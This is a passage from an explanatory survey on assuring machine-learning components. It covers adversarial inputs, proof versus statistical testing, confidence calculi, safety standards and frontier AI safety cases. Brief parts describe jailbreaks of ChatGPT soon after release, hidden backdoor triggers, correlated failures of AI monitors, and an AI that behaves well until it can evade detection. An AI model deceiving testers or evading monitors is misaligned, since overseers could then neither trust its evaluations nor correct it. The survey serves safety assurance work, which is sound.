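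Developers who use one AI system to monitor another face a similar problem. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests training the monitors on different data and measuring whether their mistakes still coincide. A telecommunications practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted separate AI systems to generate the code and the guardrails around it, for the same reason that developers should not test their own work. Even if two systems rarely make mistakes together in ordinary use, that is poor protection against someone who looks for an input that defeats both.

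### When someone looks for the failure

Suppose the shuttle's component misses people who wear a certain pattern, which in ordinary use appears in one encounter in a million. That failure rate is well within M2's target of 10⁻³. Then a student discovers the pattern and prints it on a T-shirt. If one person wearing the shirt crosses the shuttle's path each day, the failure occurs in one encounter in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as before, even though the network has not changed.

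People searching for failures don't have to try inputs at random. If one in a million ordinary inputs causes a failure, and all of those inputs lie within a recognisable thousandth of the total, a person who tries only that thousandth will find a failure once in 1,000 attempts on average.

| Who chooses the inputs | Chance of failure per attempt | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts |
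|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| Someone searching the right thousandth of inputs | 10⁻³ | 63% |
| Someone who already knows an input that fails | 1 | 100% |
| Anyone, if a valid proof covers all these inputs | 0 | 0% |

A test on three million ordinary inputs could correctly support the figure in the first row, but it would provide no evidence about the next two rows. The last row does not depend on who chooses the inputs, because no input causes a failure.

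An attacker can still use inputs outside the set that the proof covers. A printed shirt changes an image far more than sensor noise does, so a certificate for M3 does not protect against it. Attackers can also target the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that hackers defeated through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

A flaw in the proof is also more dangerous if an attacker can find it. With 1% doubt about the proof, 2,995 successful tests reduced M1's expected failure probability to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, because a flaw the tests missed would rarely cause a failure in ordinary use. An attacker who found that flaw could trigger it every time, and the expected probability could then return to almost 1%, a thousand times M1's target.

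Developers who have only statistics can try to slow the search. Clymer and colleagues suggest locking users out for longer after each detected attempt, as a phone does after wrong PINs. If the wait grows by a minute each time, the person searching the right thousandth of inputs would need more than five months for an even chance of success. Someone with many accounts would need much less time. An attacker might also find the input on a publicly available model and use it on the protected one, so developers have to show that such attacks do not transfer.

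The inputs can change even without an attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once the cars are familiar. Staged deployment, in which developers gradually widen a system's use, lets them notice such failures while there are still few. It works less well if many failures happen at once. Clymer and colleagues' most worrying case is an AI system that behaves well until it has a good chance of getting away with harm. Tests of such a system would differ from real use in whether it has that chance, and its behavior depends on that.

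### Harms that nobody can specify

Language models have this problem and also lack specifications. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it by testing would be as hard as breaking a cryptographic code.

Proof would solve the problem of users who search for failures if anyone could state what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of both. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. They could also use a simpler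 measure that correlates with harm, but the correlation may break down once a capable system optimises for that measure.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby add that some of the worst harms involve no malfunction. For example, a model that correctly answers a question about biological weapons has done what the user asked. Statistical testing also requires a definition of failure, so two judges who disagree about which answers are harmful will calculate different failure rates from the same test.

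Some narrower requirements are precise. A developer can require that a loan decision stay the same when only the applicant's stated race changes. Like M3, this requirement compares two runs. A model that meets it could still discriminate by inferring race from a postcode. Conventional software can check some other outputs, such as computer code or a delivery schedule, no matter how the model produced them.

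Engineers can also move the safety requirement from the model to the machine that would be used to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences is far easier to specify than harmful advice, but an attacker would look for a dangerous sequence that is not on the list. Direct proofs about language models are still much more limited, and mostly cover changes to the input smaller than replacing one word.

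### Can anyone calculate confidence in an argument?

The 1% doubt about M1's proof expresses confidence in an argument as a number, and some researchers distrust all such numbers. Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods for calculating them in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found little evidence that the methods worked in practice and showed that they could give implausible results. Cheng, Schuster and Burton, in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), turned part of a safety argument for a pedestrian detector into formal proof obligations. This showed that the argument's conclusion did not follow without additional claims, so a high confidence score for the original version would have been unjustified.

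Many of the disputed methods use *Dempster-Shafer theory*, which lets people assign part of their belief to "don't know". The theory's rule for combining opinions multiplies them, discards the combinations that conflict, and scales up the rest to total 100%. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that this can go badly wrong. In a shuttle version of his example, two inspectors investigate a failed stop. One gives 99% to a camera fault and 1% to the brakes, while the other gives 99% to the network and 1% to the brakes. They agree only on the brakes, so the rule gives 100% to the brakes, although both inspectors thought them a very unlikely cause.

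If each inspector instead assigns 10% to "don't know" and scales down the other figures, the result is 47% for the camera, 47% for the network, 1% for the brakes and 5% undecided. This is much more sensible, but a modest change in the inputs has cut the figure for the brakes from 100% to 1%.

*Subjective logic* is a related method that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend it to whole assurance cases. Given r observations in favour of a claim and s against, they calculate

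belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The shuttle's tests show how easy this formula is to misuse. After 2,995 demands without a failure of either kind, the formula gives the same opinion about M1 and M2 because it does not include the target.

| Claim | Belief from the formula | Confidence that the tests support |
|---|---|---|
| M2's probability is at most 10⁻³ | 99.93% | 95% |
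| M1's probability is at most 10⁻⁵ | 99.93% | 3% |

The formula's belief is close to the share of demands that succeeded, which is different from confidence that the failure probability is below a limit. Subjective logic can keep the two separate, because each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over the success rate. Under these distributions, the probability of meeting the target is 95% for M2 and 3% for M1.

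In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use the simpler reading in an example about a traffic-cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so their belief in the performance claim starts at 0.956. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may be poor. But the counts alone don't show whether missing one cone in 23 is acceptable, because that depends on the requirement.

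Counting the same evidence twice also makes the combined claim look more certain than it is. When two sources are independent, subjective logic in effect adds up their observations. Applied to two reports on the same 2,995 encounters, this rule would count 5,990 encounters and halve the uncertainty. A different rule averages the opinions when evidence is dependent, but the assessor has to notice that the reports share their data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often violate the assumption of independence.

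Their method partly answers the objection about missing links. Each step from evidence to a conclusion has its own opinion, which someone must justify. In their example, every step has a belief of 0.95, so even perfect evidence gives a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim. However, an expert who hasn't noticed a gap in the reasoning may still give that step 0.95, and nobody can assign a number to a claim that is missing from the diagram.

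Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also update these opinions while the system is in use. With an ordinary statistical update, ten more missed cones in a row would lower the detector's estimated success rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%, so they chose a rule that cuts confidence immediately after a violation. This makes the number more useful as an alarm but harder to interpret as a probability.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, prefer to make each step deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. For the shuttle, the step from M2's bound to an acceptable collision rate then needs explicit claims that the test was representative, that the labels were right, and that the attendant overlooks at most one missed obstacle in 100. If one of these is missing, a reviewer can see that the conclusion does not follow.

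Koopman objects that arguments about self-driving cars can't be deductive, because nobody can fully predict an open world. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers can state the uncertain parts as explicit claims, then monitor them or accept the remaining risk. Their approach seems the better way to find gaps. Numbers remain useful for evidence such as test results, where an assessor can check the calculation. Herd and colleagues report that few practitioners have adopted numerical methods for whole arguments, mainly because these methods take more effort and come with too little guidance.

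### Guards or guarantees

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any such argument can give strong assurance of a learned component. They take strong assurance to mean failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour, which requires near-complete understanding of how the component works. They see most formal proofs about neural networks as more like ruling out particular coding faults than proving a program correct. Safety should therefore come, in their view, from conventional guards that engineers understand.

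This is straightforward when a guard can do without learned perception. An ordinary navigation system can keep a drone inside a permitted area, however badly the drone's learned controller behaves. A shuttle on its own fenced track would not need sophisticated perception either. On a shared path, a conventional guard may be able to do little more than brake hard whenever something is close. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a second learned system, with different perception, to make emergency braking rarer, but would not rely on it for the final guarantee.

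Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers can obtain quantitative guarantees for AI systems, including very capable ones. Their approach needs three things:

- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification of acceptable effects
- a verifier that proves the specification holds in the world model, or puts a sound limit on the probability that it does not.

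AI has been compared with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

The specification can describe the whole system. The shuttle's engineers could require that the vehicle never hit a pedestrian, and include people, brakes and cameras in the world model, instead of defining a pedestrian in pixels. The model could allow people to move in any way within stated limits, and the proof would cover every such movement, so the model wouldn't have to predict exactly what people do.

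An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model makes them explicit. They also propose including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

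(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Even a small ε adds up over many decisions. If the shuttle makes ten decisions a second for eight hours, n is 288,000, and an ε of one in a million guarantees only a 75% chance that the proved property will hold all day. Raising this to 99.9% would require an ε of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. To support that figure by testing alone, the engineers would need about 3,000 days (more than eight years) without a modelling error. The proof therefore replaces some of the testing of the network with testing of the model.

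Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Dalrymple and colleagues want an independent check on the AI system's outputs that uses a model of the world, along with monitoring in service and a trustworthy backup. The two groups disagree about whether anyone can justify strong confidence in that model when it depends on learned perception. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers can learn such models from data, have experts audit them and allow for their errors. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assured perception an unsolved problem and call the proposal speculative.

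They therefore disagree about M2 but hardly about M1, which requires no knowledge of what is in the road.

Developments in verifiers since 2024 have favoured those who argue for safety guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the specialised work of verification. In the 2026 verification competition, a tool built with an AI programming assistant came second.

Progress on the other two parts is much less clear. The competition's proofs about a moving drone and a taxiing aircraft each rely on a second network that only approximates the drone's movement or the camera's view. Neither result includes a world model of a street full of people or shows how to specify most harms from a language model. But Bloomfield and Rushby have not solved the perception problem either, and they call for working examples of assured perception and of the guarded systems they recommend.

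The dispute matters less for the campus shuttle than for faster vehicles. M2's target of 10⁻³ is at the level Bloomfield and Rushby call weak assurance. A month of valid tests can support it, though they warn that valid tests are demanding. At walking pace, an attendant can also catch most of the misses. A motorway vehicle with a target of 10⁻⁷ would need either a guard that reliably perceives fast traffic or a world model accurate enough to support a proof, and neither camp has yet shown how to build one.

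## Which of these arguments do regulators and standards accept?

Safety standards developed around conventional software, and the shuttle's argument does not fit them well. The standards set numerical targets for what a machine does, but for its software they require careful development rather than a failure rate.

### Numbers for functions, rigour for software

As Kläs and colleagues explain, IEC 61508, the basic industrial standard, sets a target failure rate for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a target failure probability per demand for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency stop. Engineers can assign part of the target to a relay or a valve, but not to the software. For software, the standard recommends development methods that become stricter as the risk grows.

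This approach has a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures that did occur to the requirements. Aircraft developers achieved this record mainly with code reviews, automatic code analysis and tests, and with very little formal proof.

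Developers of learned components can't simply copy these methods, as *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) explains. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it serves, but can't do the same for an individual network weight. Standards also call for tests that exercise all the code, because untested code may do something nobody asked for. A network runs nearly the same code on every image, so testing it on a single random image can come close to meeting this criterion.

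A more basic conflict is that rigorous development aims to leave no dangerous faults, but everyone expects a neural network that detects obstacles in camera images to miss some. A regulator must either refuse such a component or accept a failure rate for it.

Kläs and colleagues would accept a failure rate, and mention two principles for setting the target rate. Under *minimum endogenous mortality*, a new technology must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Under *positive risk balance*, it must do less harm than whatever it replaces. Engineers would apply one of these principles to the whole function, then use a fault tree to work out the component's share of that target.

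### What the current documents ask for

| Document | Date or status | Room for proof and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial safety | 2010 edition | Targets for whole functions; formal methods and statistical testing among the techniques for software |
| ISO 21448, road vehicles | 2022 | Developers set a limit on the remaining risk and test against it |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | 2024 | Covers three causes of unsafe behaviour |
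| UL 4600, autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 | Any evidence that supports a claim in the safety case |
| EASA concept paper, aviation | Issue 02, 2024; Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | A probability for each failure mode; formal methods for robustness |
| ARP6983/ED-324, aviation | Still in development in June 2026 | Guidelines for development and assurance |

ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that can't pick out a dark coat at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 adds to it for AI and, according to Thomas and Conrad, covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Most of the shuttle's missed obstacles would be insufficient outputs, while a wrong limit in its clipping code would be a systematic error. These categories divide problems by cause instead of by failure mode, but engineers could still use different evidence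 for each category.

UL 4600 gives developers the most freedom. It requires a safety case in which, as the National Academies put it, evidence and logical reasoning support each claim. A developer could therefore use a proof for M1 (commands outside the permitted range) and a test for M2 (missed obstacles). The drawback is that much depends on the reviewer's judgement.

IEC 61508 also has a companion on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A draft specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, covers formal methods and simulation for AI systems and treats them as a complement to testing. The shuttle case supports that position, since M1's proof needed a few hundred successful tests to limit the risk from a possible error in the proof.

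### A probability for each failure mode

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to the shuttle's argument. In the second issue of its concept paper, EASA suggests that developers list a learned component's failure modes, choose a performance measure for each, and convert the results into probabilities. In a quantitative safety assessment, these estimates must be conservative. Developers then add a margin for performance on new data and account for any conventional software that filters the network's output. They also look for conditions in which errors concentrate, which could reveal a network that misses every wheelchair user.

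EASA handles doubt about the evidence differently. Where necessary, developers numerically estimate the effects of uncertainty in the world, such as sensor noise. They address uncertainty from lack of knowledge through *learning assurance*, a disciplined process for collecting data, training the network and verifying it. So M2 would get a failure probability, but the 1% doubt about M1's proof would have no obvious place in the calculation. EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

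One learning-assurance objective is a bound on how much worse the network may do in service than in training. EASA gives this example, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

gap < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. To get a gap below 10⁻³, M2's whole target, with 95% confidence, the shuttle's engineers would need about 20 million examples even for a model with d = 1, which is far simpler than any useful network. For a model with d = 10,000, they would need about 170 billion. The numbers are so large because of the square root, which makes a gap ten times smaller take roughly a hundred times as much data.

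EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and allows developers to get a bound from a large separate test set instead. For M2, that test set would again be a few thousand held-out encounters.

EASA discusses formal methods under a different objective, robustness in adverse conditions. It calls them promising but, in the current state of research, limited to local evaluations. Local evaluation suits M3, where small sensor noise changes a decision. EASA also suggests using verifiers to find inputs on which the network fails, so that developers can retrain it on them. But its suggested steps for calculating a failure mode's probability use only performance measures and generalisation bounds, so the shuttle's engineers would have to make their own case for counting M1's proof in that calculation.

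EASA will not at first accept learned components at the two strictest assurance levels for aircraft equipment, which apply when a failure could have the gravest consequences. It also will not accept components that continue learning in service. Excluding the two strictest levels keeps learned components away from the targets that are hardest to test. Once a component is in use, developers must record data for checking whether their original assumptions still hold.

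In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The shuttle's engineers would need evidence that the attendant overlooks only one missed obstacle in 100. EASA also proposes that AI-based tools may need no approval of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output. By that reasoning, developers could use an AI system to search for proofs if a separate program checked every proof.

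These ideas are not yet binding rules. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. According to *Navigating the Runway*, in the trade publication Halldale, they also limit how critical an AI system may be at first and rule out continuous learning in safety-related systems. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to separate parts of aviation. EASA (2026) also opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until August. It extends the guidance to more techniques and to operations with no human user present.

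The industry's own standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Thomas and Conrad note that the committee had planned to publish ARP6983/ED-324 by the end of 2024. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the new target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month.

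### An estimator that engineers could partly verify

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace tried out formal methods on a network that estimates a part's remaining useful life, meaning how much longer it can stay in service. EASA describes the project as a search for opportunities to use formal methods in learning assurance. The engineers used statistical methods to check the quality of the data, and formal verification to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. Monotonicity would mean, for example, that worse signs of wear never lengthen the estimate.

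A network can have all these properties and still be inaccurate. One that always predicted 1,000 hours would be stable and robust, and more wear would never lengthen its estimate, but it would be useless. Engineers have to compare the predictions with the lives of real parts to find out how accurate they are, just as the shuttle's engineers have to test M2 on real obstacles. The study also left open how to verify networks with many more inputs.

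Proof can sometimes cover accuracy too. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, describes a method for networks that approximate a known function of a few inputs, each within a fixed range. A verifier divides the input space into smaller and smaller pieces and derives a guaranteed limit on the network's error. Unlike the statistical bounds in EASA's guidance, this limit has no confidence level. The method couldn't bound the error of a camera network, because nobody has a formula for the right answer to every image.

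### A railway that has to rely on tests

Thomas and Conrad examine a perception system for driverless trains. It must detect dangerous objects on the track and people who stray too close, without causing unjustified emergency braking. As with M2, nobody can write a specification in terms of pixels, so the main claim has to be a rareness claim. The first difficulty is deciding how rare failures must be.

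The safe.trAIn research project considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate. It extended an earlier analysis that had assigned IEC 61508-style integrity levels from the lowest to the third of four. Another approach is to require the system to match a human train driver, but the target then depends on how driver performance is measured. If drivers make one error in 1,000 hours, the target is strict. However, one study found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, which would justify a much looser target. The 30% figure probably reflects trains' long braking distances as well as drivers' eyesight, so it is a poor measure of how well a camera needs to see.

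Supporting a 1% limit on missed obstacles with 95% confidence takes only 299 encounters, if the system detects every obstacle. Making those encounters representative is much harder because obstacles on railways are rare. The project therefore plans to test with both real and simulated data, alongside measures such as monitoring in service.

Thomas and Conrad also favour dividing the operating conditions into many narrowly defined situations and testing each one. This would reveal a network that does well on average but fails in snow. It also takes more tests. With 50 situations, the engineers would need about 34,000 successful encounters to be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 1% in all of them.

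Even then, Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only the lower levels of safety integrity. They would add conventional checks, dissimilar networks, and comparisons with maps and other sensors. Their case contains no proof that the system detects obstacles, and the target is still unsettled. The railway software standard, EN 50716, mentions AI but doesn't explain how to certify it.

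### Building the case with AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps engineers organise such evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
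3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the training.
5. Verify the trained model on inputs it did not see in training.
6. Show that it remains safe when installed in the vehicle.

Each stage has a template argument with blanks for the engineers to fill in. If verification shows that the model fails in certain conditions, they return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more data or revise a requirement.

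The main example is a road sign detector. It can miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one. It can also read a sign correctly but get its location wrong. If it assigns a stop sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway, the car may brake in front of fast traffic. A single accuracy score would count these errors equally, although their consequences differ greatly.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety claims from claims about reliability or performance. A miss rate of 10⁻³ is a reliability claim. It supports a safety claim only when combined with facts about the vehicle, such as its speed and who else can stop it. AMLAS therefore derives safety requirements from the hazard analysis and has no universal pass mark. Each of the shuttle's three failure modes could become a requirement with its own evidence.

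### Limits on what nuclear engineers may claim

The British nuclear industry is stricter about how separate lines of evidence support each other. Stroud's slides from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), describe a justification with two "legs". In the first, *production excellence*, assessors compare the supplier's work with standards such as IEC 61508, and extra measures make up for any gaps. In the second, people independent of the supplier examine the product in different ways, which can include statistical testing. The same use of a technique can't count towards both legs.

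If the shuttle's developers had used their 2,995 test encounters for the first leg, they would have needed different evidence for the second. This rule helps prevent one mistake from undermining both legs, as the faulty distance scale can undermine both the braking proof and the tests. But the two legs separate evidence by who produced it and how, not by failure mode.

Assessors can also impose a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability they will credit to any one system, however good its evidence. Similar caution led to the requirement that Sizewell B's main protection software have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻³.

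A claim limit of 10⁻³ would just allow the shuttle's targets for M2 and M3. It would rule out claiming M1's target of 10⁻⁵ for the network alone, even if the network clipped its own output and the proof took one line. The engineers would have to put the clipping in a separate guard and seek credit for it as a second system. Even a simple proof can't show that the designers chose the right clipping limit. A guard that uses the same clipping limit can't show this either, which is why Littlewood and Rushby compared claim limits with their term for shared faults.

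Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has not yet decided how to treat machine-learning components. Earlier research for ONR found that its safety principles are sound but that the guidance needs interpretation before assessors can apply it to AI. A newer route map on ONR's website, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, describes the technology's maturity as low and says that progress depends on research across the nuclear and AI industries. ONR has also discussed two applications with developers, but *Regulatory sandboxing accelerating safe and secure deployment of artificial intelligence* states that its findings are not a formal regulatory position.

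### What frontier developers offer

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems use safety cases, but support them with different evidence than usual. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how people build such cases. In one common kind, developers argue *inability*, meaning that the model can't carry out a certain dangerous task, such as a cyberattack. This has the form of a correctness claim, a claim that something never happens, but developers support it with experiments because nobody can derive a large model's abilities from its design.

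Statistics can't turn such experiments into a proof. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to complete a dangerous task, and none succeeds. By the zero-failure rule, this supports an upper limit of 1% on the chance that an attempt succeeds, with 95% confidence. If users then make 100,000 similar attempts, as many as 1,000 could succeed without contradicting the test. People who search for a weakness may succeed more often, because their attempts will not resemble the testers'.

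Other cases avoid an absolute claim by arguing that the model is no worse than an existing person or system. Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody certified that baseline either. Comparing a driverless train with a human driver raises the same difficulty. Many applications also use models that another company can update without notice, and neither a test nor a proof automatically carries over to the new version.

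Lee and colleagues list formal methods as possible evidence, but a proof needs a precise property. A failure probability needs a definition of failure and an operating distribution, and the developer of a general-purpose model has little control over either. Aviation avoids this problem by never certifying software alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and judges software by its function in a particular aircraft.

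Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and national frameworks for frontier AI in 2024 and found only weak forms of assurance, such as *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Red teaming can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't show that no harmful input exists. It also doesn't give a probability of failure, because the testers deliberately choose unusual inputs. The frameworks proposed to fix faults by adjusting the model and didn't mention an independent guard, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

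The exception was the research programme on guaranteed safe AI, which aims for proofs or sound limits on probability. By Bloomfield and Rushby's count, it covers only three of the eight steps in developing a critical system. They think it gives too little attention to hazard analysis, checking the requirements and the overall assurance case. Published work on frontier safety cases does contain some probabilities. One example is the 21.8% confidence that a developer would take a dangerous system offline within a week, which measures confidence in an argument rather than how often a model fails.
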